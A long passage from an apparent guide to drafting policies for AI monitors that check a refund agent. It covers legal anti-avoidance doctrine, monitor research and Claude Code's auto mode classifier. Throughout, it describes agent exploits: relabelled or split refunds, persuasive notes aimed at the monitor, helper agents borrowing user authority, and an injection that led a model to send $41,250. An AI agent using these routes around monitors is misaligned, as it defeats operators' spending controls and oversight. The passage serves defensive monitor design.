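In *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan described how precise rules are vulnerable to creative compliance, which means using the form of the law to escape its control without breaking it. One of their examples was companies that arranged their borrowing to keep the debt off the balance sheet. A precise rule helps such a company because it can read the exact definition it has to avoid. The exploits in SocioHack look very similar, since a model's later plans borrowed the language of the patches but kept the forbidden mechanism.

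A monitor that considers a policy's purpose as well as its wording leaves the agent fewer ways to exploit the wording. In the US case *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), a taxpayer met every element of a statutory definition but still lost because the court considered the statute's purpose.

Gregory owned a company, United Mortgage, that held 1,000 shares in another firm. If United had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, she set up a new company, Averill, on 18 September 1928. Three days later United transferred the shares to Averill, which issued its own shares to Gregory. On 24 September she dissolved Averill, took the original shares and sold them for $133,333.33. She reported a capital gain of $76,007.88 and no dividend. The law exempted shareholders from tax on certain distributions made as part of a "reorganization", which it defined as a transfer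 of assets to a company that the transferor or its shareholders control immediately afterwards. United's transfer to Averill met that definition.

Sutherland, who wrote the Supreme Court's opinion, accepted that people may reduce their taxes by any means the law permits, and he set Gregory's motive aside. He asked whether she had done "the thing which the statute intended". Averill had existed for six days, done no business and served only to pass on the shares. The court therefore treated the transaction as a transfer of shares disguised as a reorganisation.

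Policy authors can borrow the court's approach, which didn't depend on knowing what Gregory intended. A monitor can likewise judge a payment by what it did, without determining the agent's intentions. The $900 credit did everything a refund would have done, and it is hard to see it as an apology.

The court also had some text to rely on, since the statute required a transfer made under a plan of reorganisation, which Sutherland took to mean reorganising a business. The Second Circuit judges whose decision he upheld were more open about the conflict between wording and purpose. In *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934), they said the facts might match the dictionary definition of every term and still fall outside what Congress meant, but they also conceded that a more detailed statute leaves less room for interpretation. A policy author who writes 40 precise clauses and then expects the monitor to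 consider the purpose is giving it conflicting guidance, because a long list suggests that the author deliberately left out whatever is missing.

### How sure does the monitor have to be?

*Gregory* doesn't establish how clear an abuse must be before a judge may look past the words. The UK Parliament addressed that question for tax in 2013. Under its *General anti-abuse rule*, an arrangement is abusive if it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Courts consider whether the result fits the principles and policy behind the tax provisions, whether the arrangement involves contrived or abnormal steps, and whether the taxpayer meant to exploit a shortcoming in the law.

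The repeated "reasonable" is deliberate. *General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) guidance* (2020), published by HMRC, the UK tax authority, calls this the double reasonableness test. Whatever their own view, judges ask whether anyone could reasonably consider the arrangement reasonable, and if so, the taxpayer wins. The guidance excludes the view that drafters have to get the law right and everyone else may exploit their mistakes, however common that view may be.

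Other safeguards also limit HMRC's use of the rule. HMRC bears the burden of proof, according to the official notes to the *Finance Act 2013* (2013), and it must get an independent panel's opinion before making a final decision to apply the rule. Courts must take that opinion into account.

The test translates well into an instruction for a monitor: if the wording allows a payment, block it only when no sensible manager at the company could think it acceptable without approval. The monitor would then block a $900 credit for a returned laptop. A $60 credit for a scratched table would easily pass. Exchanging one $900 laptop for another would also pass, because sensible managers could disagree about whether it needs approval. Under this instruction, the monitor has to judge what range of views other people might hold, which leaves it less room to apply a theory of its own.

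Some tax lawyers expected the rule to overreach. Macfarlanes' *The GAAR* (2012), written by a London law firm before the rule took effect, warned that a filter based on reasonableness instead of artificiality would bring considerable uncertainty into normal tax planning. According to Tax Journal's *Reasonable to avoid s 455 but is it an unreasonable charge*, the panel issued nearly two dozen opinions, and until 2022 every one went against the taxpayer. That record is weak evidence for the firm's warning about ordinary planning, because HMRC chooses which cases to refer and presumably picks the worst.

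In the 2022 exception, a company had lent £10.8 million to its director and majority shareholder, and a tax charge was due if he didn't repay in time. He repaid with money borrowed from the company's own subsidiary. *GAAR advisory panel backs UK taxpayer in anti-abuse dispute for first time* (Out-Law News) reports that the panel found this clearly defeated the policy behind the charge and exploited a shortcoming in the law. The GAAR Advisory Panel (2022) still judged it a reasonable course of action. None of the steps was contrived, and the law's failure to cover loans within a group was "a big and obvious matter" that the panel didn't think an anti-abuse rule could repair. The rule is still in use, and in July 2026 the GAAR Advisory Panel (2026) found against a scheme for disguising pay.

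A monitor applying the same test might well decide that an uncapped exemption for goodwill credits is a big and obvious gap too. It could still block the $900 credit after a refused refund, because the switch from refund to credit is contrived. The case for blocking large credits would be weaker if the agent offered them routinely. The $50 cap is the better remedy there, and a policy's author shouldn't rely on purposive reading to supply a limit that takes one line to write.

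Broad tests also tend to lead to more detailed rules. McBarnet and Whelan warned in 1991 that people subject to a vague standard ask for guidance, which gives them something new to design around. HMRC's published worked examples of what is and isn't abusive run past 100 pages. They make the standard more predictable but somewhat less open.

### What people and models do when text and purpose conflict

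Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida tested Hart's and Fuller's positions on ordinary people in *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2020). Both the text and the purpose of a rule influenced whether people thought someone had broken it, and the text mattered more overall. Purpose had more influence on quick, spontaneous judgements.

Nunes and colleagues report a later experiment by Flanagan and colleagues that measured the effect of time. Some participants had to answer within four seconds, and others had to wait 15 seconds before answering. On a scale where 1 means that a factor decides every answer, the effect of the text was 0.48 for the hurried group and 0.66 for the group that waited. The effect of purpose was 0.39 for the hurried group and 0.24 for the group that waited. People become more literal when they stop to think, possibly because they suppress a first moral reaction.

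Literal reading also helps people agree. In *Coordination and Expertise Foster Legal Textualism* (2022), Hannikainen and colleagues found that players relied more on a rule's literal meaning when they were rewarded for reaching the same verdict as a partner they couldn't talk to. People disagree about a rule's purpose, but they can usually guess how someone else will read its words. This is an argument for literal monitors where several monitors, or several versions of one, must give matching verdicts.

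More reasoning doesn't affect models the way more time affects people. Nunes and colleagues varied how much five recent models reasoned before answering, and for most of them it made no detectable difference. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect of the text fell from 0.79 at low effort to 0.69 at high effort, the opposite of the change in people. In a small sample of written reasoning, the models tended to argue from the text even when only the purpose had been violated, and few mentioned the purpose. A policy author who wants the monitor to consider purpose has to ask for it, because more reasoning won't reliably have that effect.

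Small changes in a story also mattered. The researchers wrote new cases that closely matched the originals, for example replacing a naughty monkey in a restaurant with a squawking parrot. Both people and models gave the text slightly less weight in the new cases. The researchers hadn't predicted this and couldn't fully explain it.

### How much AI judges disagree

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how far models differ when they apply the same rule. The researchers took 56 rules from the published principles for Anthropic's Claude models and asked five open models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, including a requirement to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit",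 this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

The rules in the study are much vaguer than a $500 limit, so the refund rule should produce far less disagreement. An instruction such as "block payments that defeat the purpose of this policy" is closer to the study's rules.

To score disagreement, the researchers used entropy. If p is the share of judges who give each verdict, the score is

H = −Σ p · log₂ p, summed over the possible verdicts.

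It is 0 when all the judges agree and 1 when they split evenly. A four-to-one split among five judges scores 0.72.

The researchers then tried two remedies. In one, they left the rule unchanged and told all five models how to read it, using one of 12 strategies adapted from legal practice. One strategy was narrow, like textualism, one was broad, like purposivism, and the other ten came from more specific conventions that courts follow. They tested this on the five most disputed rules, and for each one the models disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when given no strategy. How much a strategy helped depended on the rule, and only a few of the 12 helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. Still, a policy author can make verdicts more consistent just by telling the monitor how to read the rule.

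The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. In this test, a single model judged each case 12 times, once under each strategy, and a second model revised the rule's wording to bring the 12 verdicts closer together.

| Original rule for a response | Revised rule | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Don't promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
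| Respect privacy, property and similar rights | Don't infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, speech and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The score would be 0.413 if one of the 12 verdicts differed from the other 11 in every conversation. To produce the score after the revision, that would have to happen in only about 8% of conversations.

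Some of this agreement arose because the revised rules required less. Three of the revisions turned a duty into a prohibition, such as changing a rule to oppose torture into a rule not to promote it. Judges can disagree about whether a soup recipe meets the first rule, but it clearly meets the second. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but an author who makes a purpose easier to apply in this way should still check what it no longer requires.

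He and his colleagues also point out that consistent verdicts may not match what the rule's author intended. For example, five monitors that read the rule literally would all classify a $900 goodwill credit as not a refund.

### Will a purposive monitor invent purposes?

He and colleagues give an example of overreach, in which they had GPT-4 play the operator of an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. A passenger had mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus, and when a couple insisted on going to the lobby, the model locked them in the elevator for their own safety. It later let them out because it reasoned that holding them longer might do more harm than good. Nobody had asked the model to enforce public health orders, though this was only one conversation with an old model.

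The panel of five models gives the worry some broader support. When a narrow and a broad reading led to opposite verdicts, all five favored the broad reading on average if they had no instruction on how to read. The experiments by Nunes and colleagues suggest the opposite, since the models they tested gave more weight to the text and often missed cases that violated only a rule's purpose.

The rules probably explain much of the difference. A ban on dogs in a restaurant has a clear literal meaning, and the models were given its purpose, which was to prevent noise. "Minimise existential risks for humanity" has almost no literal meaning, so a judge has to supply most of the content. If that is right, invention is mainly a danger where the wording is vague and the author hasn't stated the purpose. When a concrete rule comes with a stated purpose, the greater risk is that the monitor still reads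 it too literally.

Neither study measured how many harmless payments a purposive monitor would block. A broad reading doesn't necessarily lead to more blocking, because more responses may count as fulfilling a duty when it is read broadly. The objection therefore justifies a high threshold, like the double reasonableness test, and a trial on the company's own cases, but it doesn't rule out purposive reading.

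A monitor that considers a policy's purpose can also be persuaded to allow what the wording forbids. For example, an agent that wants to pay a $900 refund without approval could argue that the rule exists to prevent careless payouts and that it has taken care with this one. The policy's author can rule out such arguments by having the monitor block everything the wording forbids, however good the agent's reason, and use the purpose only to block additional actions.

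| Case under the original refund rule | Words only | Purpose decides | Purpose can only add blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 credit for a late parcel | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| $900 credit for a returned laptop | Allows | Blocks | Blocks |
| $900 refund without approval, with a persuasive note | Blocks | May allow | Blocks |
| $700 refund that the owner approved, but no manager did | Blocks | Allows | Blocks |
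| $900 laptop exchanged for another | Allows | Depends on the purpose the monitor assumes | Allows, because sensible managers could disagree |

The owner's $700 refund still has to wait for a manager. That is a nuisance, but a manager can approve it in a minute, and the agent can't persuade the monitor to waive its limits.

### Severity, reversibility, volume and appeals

The right mix can differ from rule to rule, and some deployed monitors already combine fixed prohibitions with flexible ones. A simple calculation shows where purposive reading is worth its false alarms. Let p be the probability that a payment defeats the purpose, L the loss if it does, and C the cost of blocking it wrongly. Blocking is worthwhile when p · L is greater than (1 − p) · C, or

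p > C / (C + L).

Suppose a false alarm costs $15 in staff time and annoyance. For a $900 payment the threshold is 1.6%, so even a slight suspicion justifies asking a manager. For a $20 credit it is 43%, so the monitor may as well apply the rule as worded. The monitor can't estimate p precisely enough to use the formula, but the policy's author can use it to decide which rules deserve a purposive reading and how demanding the test should be.

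L rises with the severity of the harm. For the gravest harms, such as deleting the company's customer records, the author needs a fixed prohibition that holds whatever argument is offered. The author also needs a reading based on the rule's purpose, to catch other ways of destroying the same data, and this is worth the false alarms. L falls if the company can undo the action. A store credit that the company can cancel before the customer spends it might put only a fifth of the $900 at risk, which would raise the threshold to 7.7%.

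Kaplow's argument favours a fixed rule for decisions made hundreds of times a day, and a higher volume also produces more false alarms. If the monitor wrongly blocks 2% of cases, a shop that handles 150 complaints a day has three false alarms to sort out, while a retailer that handles 30,000 has 600. The retailer would do better to apply the policy's literal wording to routine payments and consider its purpose only for large ones.

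C stays low if customers can appeal to a person who can release a legitimate payment within the hour. Without appeals, a wrong verdict is final. Blocking a customer's legitimate $900 refund might then cost the company $300 in lost business, which would raise the threshold from 1.6% to 25%. Appeals also show the policy's author where the monitor has misinterpreted the purpose. A company that can't provide them should keep its monitor close to the wording and improve its rules instead.

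## Drafting the policy clause by clause

A company that wants its monitor to consider the purpose of the refund rule has to state that purpose in the policy, along with the limits, the exceptions and what counts as approval. Drafting the policy takes nine steps. The first eight each produce a clause, and the ninth adds examples. The order matters because later clauses use terms and totals defined in earlier ones.

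### Purpose, payments and totals

The author starts with the outcome to prevent:

> 1. No customer should receive a large sum from the company unless a manager has agreed to it.

The original rule didn't include its purpose, so a monitor had to infer one. A monitor that took the purpose to be protecting profits might block a deserved $200 apology credit, while one that took it to be stopping fraud might allow a $900 credit to an honest customer.

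A monitor also seems to judge better when it can read the policy behind its instructions. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested a monitor on the simulated airline in τ²-bench, using checklists that a model had derived from the airline's policy. With the checklists alone, the monitor blocked 60.1% of the calls it reviewed. When it also had the original policy, it blocked 44.1% and was just as good at stopping forbidden requests. The policy helped it recognise which checklist items didn't apply. However, the monitor with only the checklists also had to block any call with an unmet item, so the missing policy may not explain the whole difference.

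Next, the author defines the regulated act by its effect:

> 2. A payment is anything that gives a customer money, or credit that the customer can withdraw, whatever the agent calls it and whichever tool it uses.

A policy that says only "refund" doesn't cover price corrections. Defining the act by the tool that performs it risks blocking permitted acts too, because one tool can do several things. The airline's booking software uses the same tool to change flights and cabins. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) turned the airline's policy into software rules and attached the ban on changing basic economy flights to that tool. The rules therefore also blocked cabin upgrades that the policy permits, which accidentally closed the upgrade loophole.

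The third clause specifies what to add up, and over what period:

> 3. A payment needs a manager's approval if it would bring the total paid on an order above $500, or the total paid to a customer over the last 30 days above $1,000. Approved payments do not count towards either total.

Unless the policy covers totals, the agent can split a refund into smaller ones, as it did with the television. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) describes a model trained to detect policy violations in agents' records and reports that most of its errors were missed violations, often of cumulative limits.

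### Categories and approval

The fourth clause settles when a case's category becomes fixed:

> 4. The customer's first message and the company's records at that time determine what a payment is for, regardless of any later change of tool or label.

Otherwise the agent can try one category, see the monitor block it, and pick another. The definition of a payment removes most of the reason to switch, since refunds and credits count towards the same totals. But the policy will treat overcharges and small apology payments more leniently, so an agent could still gain by moving a case into either category. The author should also state that a new problem opens a new case. For example, a customer who complains about a late parcel in March and returns the contents in April has two cases.

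The original rule required "a manager's approval" without defining it. The fifth clause states what counts as approval and how far it reaches:

> 5. Approval is an entry that a manager makes in the approvals system. It covers one payment, up to the stated amount, for the stated order. The agent may try again only if the payment system reports that the first attempt failed.

Without this, an agent could use one approval for two payments, or treat its own note that "the manager is fine with this" as approval. The number of changes one approval covers can also greatly affect the measured violation rate. The airline's agent needs the customer's confirmation before it changes a booking. Yu and colleagues found that an agent without a monitor broke the policy in 66.3% of its changes if each "yes" covered a single change, but the same behaviour gave a rate of 36.8% if one "yes" covered every change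 the agent had just announced.

A rule that doesn't tie consent to a particular act can also let through payments the account holder didn't want. In a banking simulation, Yu and colleagues used a rule that treated any payment to a known payee as one the account holder had requested. An attacker had hidden instructions in documents the agent read. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, sent $41,250 to known payees following those instructions, including $40,000 in a task where the user had only asked a question.

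*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes stricter software that accepts confirmation only from a trusted source, ties it to the exact action and lets the agent use it once. The software records a payment before sending it, so the agent can't send a second while the outcome of the first is unknown. Yu and colleagues go further and make the agent ask for confirmation again even after a failed attempt. Under the refund rule, a manager would then have to approve the same $1,200 twice because of a bank error, so clause 5 keeps an approval valid after a reported failure.

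### Exceptions, other routes and the default

Exceptions come sixth, once the author knows what the limits would wrongly catch:

> 6. Two kinds of payment need no approval and do not count towards the totals: repaying an overcharge, up to the amount shown by records the agent cannot change, and one goodwill credit of up to $50 per order.

Without the first exception, a customer the shop charged twice would have to wait for a manager. Without the second, so would a customer getting a $480 refund and $30 as an apology. Both exceptions have an upper limit, which the earlier wording, "Goodwill credits are not refunds", lacked.

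Monitors have particular trouble with exceptions. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models apply written safety policies to conversations. A common error was to apply an exception because one phrase resembled its condition, even though the rest of the conversation showed that the exception didn't apply. An exception defined by an amount and a record leaves a monitor less room for this mistake than one defined by a phrase such as "minor gestures of apology".

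The seventh clause is the anti-avoidance clause, which extends the rule to other routes to the same outcome:

> 7. Block any other action that gives a customer what these limits would have blocked, if no sensible manager could think it acceptable without approval. This clause never permits what another clause forbids.

If the company later lets the agent issue gift cards, the agent could settle the $900 laptop with three $300 cards. These aren't payments under clause 2, because a customer can spend a gift card but can't withdraw it. Clause 7 covers this without naming gift cards. Its reference to a sensible manager keeps it from blocking legitimate alternatives, which the wording Anthropic gave its airline agent could block.

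The eighth clause is the default for cases the policy doesn't mention:

> 8. If a record that the monitor needs is missing, or if an action that no clause covers is worth more than $500 to the customer, ask a manager. Allow any other action that no clause covers.

If the policy has no default, the monitor chooses one, and a different model may choose differently. The earlier clauses didn't settle how to handle the exchange of one $900 laptop for another. Under this clause, the exchange goes to a manager.

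The part about missing records addresses an easily overlooked problem. "Block a refund if the total is above $500" and "Allow a refund only if the total is $500 or less" give the same verdicts as long as the total is available. If the system that keeps the total breaks down, software applying the first rule allows every refund, while software applying the second blocks them all. For this reason, Yu and colleagues preferred the second form for rules about confirmation and authorisation.

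Many security systems block everything that no rule permits. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes such a default for AI agents, with a person reviewing ambiguous cases. This default can also block legitimate work. In one test by Sankar and colleagues, agents had permission to read records but not to change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of legitimate tasks that the agents completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. A real company would grant more permissions than that. The $500 threshold in clause 8 also helps legitimate work continue, because it lets the agent do small things that nobody thought to list.

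### Examples in pairs

The last step is to attach examples that separate the words of a case from its facts. Four are enough to start with:

| What the agent calls the payment | The shop charged the customer's card twice | The customer returned a laptop |
|---|---|---|
| "Price correction, $900" | Allow | Ask a manager |
| "Refund, $900" | Allow | Ask a manager |

In each row, the wording stays the same while the verdict changes, and in each column the reverse is true. A monitor shown only one allowed price correction and one blocked refund could reasonably infer that the verdict depends on the label.

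Zhang and colleagues found that models often matched keywords without checking the circumstances. GPT-5.5 sometimes flagged a chatbot for a statement that the chatbot had only attributed to someone else or had denied.

A model can help find further examples. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) includes a prompt for generating three short scenarios that comply with the first version of a policy but violate the second. An author can run it on the old and new wording of the refund rule, then swap the two versions to find cases that only the old wording would have blocked.

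### Three versions of the rule, eight cases

The eight clauses and the paired examples make up the full version. It is much longer than the original rule, so it helps to compare it with two shorter rewrites. One simply adds the exploits that the company has already seen:

> Refunds and price corrections above $500 need a manager's approval. So do goodwill credits above $50.

The other relies almost entirely on the purpose:

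> Money must not leave the company without a manager's consent. Block any payment that would defeat this purpose, whatever the agent calls it.

After the author wrote these policies, the company gave the agent a new tool that repays expenses such as return postage. The first five cases in the table are honest, and the last three are exploits. "Blocks" means the payment has to wait for a manager.

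| Case | List of known exploits | Purpose only | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 refund for a cracked mug | Allows | Blocks: a false alarm | Allows |
| $480 refund plus a $30 credit for the delay | Allows | Blocks: a false alarm | Allows |
| $900 repaid after the shop charged a card twice | Blocks: a false alarm | Blocks: a false alarm | Allows |
| Refunds of $400, $350 and $300 in one month, for three returns from separate orders | Allows | Blocks all three: a false alarm | Blocks the third: a false alarm |
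| $1,200 refund that a manager approved, sent again after the first attempt failed | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| $900 for a returned laptop, paid as "expenses" | Allows: a miss | Blocks | Blocks |
| Three $400 refunds for one television | Allows: a miss | Blocks | Blocks the second |
| $900 goodwill credit for a returned laptop | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| **Exploits caught** | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
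| **Honest cases blocked** | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The list catches the goodwill credit because the company has seen that exploit before. It misses the expenses tool, which didn't exist when the author wrote the list, and the split refund, which only a total would reveal. It also delays the customer who was charged twice, because it treats true and false corrections alike.

Because its author left out the word "large", the purpose-only version makes all of the agent's 150 payments a day wait for a manager, including the one for the mug. At $15 per false alarm, the company would spend $2,250 a day to supervise $7,500 of refunds. Putting "large" back would help, but without a dollar threshold, one monitor might stop a $400 refund and another might allow a $900 one.

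The full version still delays the customer with three returns. The company could raise the monthly limit from $1,000 to $1,500 to avoid this, but then an agent could pay the same customer $500 on each of three orders for faults that don't exist.

These results overstate how well the full version works, because its author knew the exploits in advance. They also hold only if the monitor applies each policy correctly, which is least likely for the longest one.

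### Published advice on writing for AI classifiers

Most published advice on policies for AI models comes from content moderation, where a model decides whether a post breaks a platform's rules. OpenAI's guide for gpt-oss-safeguard, written with the organisation ROOST, recommends 400 to 600 tokens for a policy, or about 300 to 450 English words. The full refund policy, including its examples, is roughly 400 tokens, near the bottom of that range. The model can handle about 10,000 tokens, but the guide warns that a long policy may confuse it. The guide also tells policy writers to avoid words such as "generally" and "usually", and to state which rule wins if two conflict.

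In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, Willner and Chakrabarti (2024) draw on their experience at OpenAI and Meta and describe a policy as a series of sieves. A model tends to place an item in the first category that fits, so the most frequent categories should come first, which usually means starting with what the platform allows. Within each category, they put exclusions before inclusions. They admit that such policies can be onerous to write and so repetitive that people find them hard to read.

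The same two people later led the work on CoPE, a small model trained to apply whatever policy it receives. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) needed policies that different readers would apply the same way. They left out criteria that depend on an author's intentions or on whether a claim is true, because readers can't judge these from the text alone.

| | OpenAI | Willner and Chakrabarti | Chakrabarti and colleagues |
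|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ideally 400 to 600 tokens | No limit | No limit |
| Definitions | Short, in their own section | Simple terms first, then others built from them | A clear definition of the subject |
| Exceptions | After the violations | Before the violations | After the violations |
| Examples | Four to six near the boundary, with both verdicts | Included and narrowly excluded content for each category | Borderline cases |
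| Unclear cases | Send them to a person | Split broad categories into smaller ones | Reword the policy until readings agree |

The advice conflicts most clearly on length and order. OpenAI's template lists violations first, but its sample spam policy begins with allowed messages. None of the three sources reports an experiment that isolates the effect of order, but *LPG* (2026) tested it and found that rearranging the rules changed the accuracy of fast monitors such as DynaGuard by up to 7.4 percentage points. It is therefore worth trying several orders with the model that will apply the policy, and repeating the comparison when the model changes.

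OpenAI and the CoPE team also treat ambiguity differently. OpenAI's approach is better for the refund agent because a manager can resolve an unclear payment in a minute, whereas a platform with billions of posts can't have a person review every doubtful one.

The CoPE team's method for finding unclear wording is useful in either setting. They asked a model to rewrite a draft policy in different words with the same meaning. An AI labelling tool then applied both versions to the same items, and the team reviewed only those with different labels. They revised the draft and repeated the process until the two sets of labels agreed closely, with an F1 score above 0.9. This score is

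F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If one set of labels is the reference, P is the share of the other set's flagged items that are also flagged in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's flagged items that are also flagged in the other set.

Agreement shows that the wording is clear, but the clause can still be wrong. Two paraphrases of "Goodwill credits are not refunds" would both allow the $900 credit, so the method would miss the problem. Disagreement can come from the model as well as the wording. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested rewrites that preserved a policy's meaning, using only cases with an undisputed answer. The rewrites changed 2.7% of verdicts for GPT-5.4-mini and about 6.5% for Gemini Flash, or 21.5% if unreadable answers count as changes.

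The CoPE team would probably object to clause 7, because what a sensible manager could accept is a matter of judgement. In *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, Willner (2026) warns that a model may be unable to apply a criterion such as "this feels creepy". He considers clear drafting the new bottleneck in content labelling. His own example, which took him about an hour to write with AI help, is a narrow policy that blocks requests to undress real people in existing photos but ignores requests for new images of fictional characters. The refund policy can't be that narrow throughout, because it has to deal with workarounds its author hasn't imagined. But clauses 2 to 6 settle most cases using amounts and records, so few have to be judged under clause 7.

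### Turning an airline's policy into software rules

Some clauses need no judgement, so a company can turn them into software. Yu and colleagues tried to automate this for the airline and online shop policies in τ²-bench. A language model read each policy five times and proposed rules built from a fixed list of conditions that software can test, such as whether a booking is in basic economy. A program then repaired or discarded rules that couldn't work and kept those that most of the five readings supported. The finished rules allowed or blocked the agent's actions without consulting a model.

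The model proposed 79 rules for the airline, 29 of them defective, and 53 for the shop, 7 of them defective. The shop's policy requires the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer, including the two tools it needed to identify them. A human reader would not take the policy that way, but software would have enforced the rule in every conversation.

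Another error passed the program's checks. A telecoms policy told the agent to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment, and the model produced a rule that banned payment requests for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by applying the rule to recorded conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully.

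After the repairs, the rules worked well:

| | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Airline: changes that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Shop: changes that broke the policy | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Airline: tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Shop: tasks completed | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The differences in completed tasks could be due to chance, but the airline agent became clearly more reliable at completing the same task several times. It also made far fewer changes, 116 instead of 353, because the software blocked many of its attempts.

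The violation rates cover only the 16 airline clauses and 11 shop clauses that Yu and colleagues encoded by hand for checking. Their system found no enforceable rule in two of the airline policy's eight sections or in four of the shop policy's 12. The agent ran on a fairly small open model, and a stronger one would probably break fewer rules to begin with.

The results support using software to apply the refund policy's totals, limits on exceptions and approval records (clauses 3, 5 and 6). A model is still needed to work out what a payment is for and to apply the anti-avoidance clause. Whoever converts the policy into rules should then replay old cases through them, because a rule can be workable and still mean the opposite of what the policy says.

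### What each extra clause costs

Each clause adds boundaries and can interact with the others. The original rule had two sentences, so there was one pair to check for conflicts, while eight clauses have 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs.

One of these pairs leaves a gap, because clause 6 allows one $50 credit per order and excludes it from both totals in clause 3. A customer with 20 old orders could therefore receive $1,000 in credits without anyone's approval. The anti-avoidance clause might cover this, but it is better to count credits towards the customer's monthly total and exclude them only from the order's total. That change would still allow the $480 refund with a $30 apology credit.

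Cao suggests four questions to ask of each clause to find such problems before a policy goes into use: whether it covers the situation, whether it handles edge cases, whether it fits with the other clauses, and whether it assumes something the text never states. Applying these questions to the airline's and shop's policies exposed all 17 loopholes in Cao's catalogue before anyone had looked at an agent's behaviour. Five of them later turned up in tasks that agents had failed. Cao also recommends fixing a gap with one general sentence in the policy, because fixes for individual cases multiply and can contradict each other.

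Adding detail to a policy makes it harder to apply as well as to write. Zhang and colleagues asked models to name every rule that a conversation violated. They began with policies of about 16 independent rules, then added exceptions and conditions, which brought the average to about 29.

| Model | Exactly right, independent rules | Exactly right, with exceptions and conditions | The same, judging one rule at a time |
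|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 51.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 42.3% |

Naming every rule a conversation violated, typically about six, is harder than deciding whether to block a payment. But the collapse in gpt-oss-safeguard's performance is still a warning to anyone who gives a specialised monitor a long policy full of exceptions. Most of the drop in performance disappeared when the monitor judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already gathered. That takes more calls to the model, but a refund monitor could make the extra calls only for the few clauses that need judgement.

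Putting several policies in one prompt causes similar trouble. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* reports that the larger model was 46.3% accurate on an internal test that required correct verdicts on several policies at once. A company that also has rules on privacy and discounts should probably give the refund monitor only the refund rules.

Length alone may matter less than these figures suggest. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a model trained to apply user-written policies, and its larger version was still 88.4% accurate on policies with 51 to 100 rules. The long and short policies came with different examples, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of length. Still, a monitor may apply 60 separate rules more accurately than 20 that modify one another. An author who needs to shorten the refund policy should therefore start with the exceptions. If the company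 caps the credit tool at $50 per order, for instance, the monitor no longer has to check that limit.

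## Deciding what the monitor sees and what follows a refusal

Clause 4 of the refund policy depends on the customer's first message, and clause 5 depends on an entry in the approvals system. A monitor that sees only the agent's note "the manager is fine with this" can't apply either clause, however well the policy is written. The company also has to decide what happens after the monitor blocks a payment, because the agent's task is still open and the agent will probably try something else.

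Anthropic and OpenAI have both published how they decided what the monitors for their programming agents see and what happens after a refusal. Anthropic's auto mode checks the actions of Claude Code, and OpenAI's Auto-review checks those of Codex. Both systems deal with agents that run into an obstacle and look for another way to finish.

### How auto mode checks an action

Claude Code originally asked users before running most commands, and they approved 93% of the requests. Auto mode passes these decisions to a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. Anthropic first released auto mode as a research preview, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

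In auto mode, Claude Code can read files and edit files inside the project without the classifier's approval. Most other actions, such as operating-system commands and web requests, need that approval. Auto mode suspends blanket permissions that the user granted earlier, such as permission to run any Python program, because otherwise the commands that can do the most damage would never reach the classifier.

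The classifier receives its policy, the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software strips out everything the agent wrote in prose and everything its tools returned. The classifier first answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, it rereads the same material and reasons step by step, checking the block rules, then the exceptions, and then whether the user authorised the action.

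Anthropic tells the classifier to judge what an action would do, not how the command looks. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs the file, the classifier has to judge the program. Several commands joined in one line count as one action. By the same principle, a script that makes three $400 refunds would count as one $1,200 payment. Three separate calls would still count as three actions, so the refund monitor also needs its running total.

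Claude Code can also hand part of a job to a second agent. That agent's instructions come from the first agent but look just like a user's, so they can appear to have the user's authority. If the refund agent told a helper to "pay this customer $900", a monitor watching only the helper would see a request and an action that matched it. The classifier therefore checks the task before the helper starts and can block it. It also checks each of the helper's actions and reviews the whole job at the end, when it can only attach a warning to the helper's report because the work is already done.

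At release, auto mode's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 lists Sonnet 5 as the default. The classifier now also reads the file that holds a project's standing instructions, and it no longer sees calls that only look something up. Auto mode is now the starting mode on every plan for people who use Claude Code in a terminal or VS Code.

### How Auto-review checks an action

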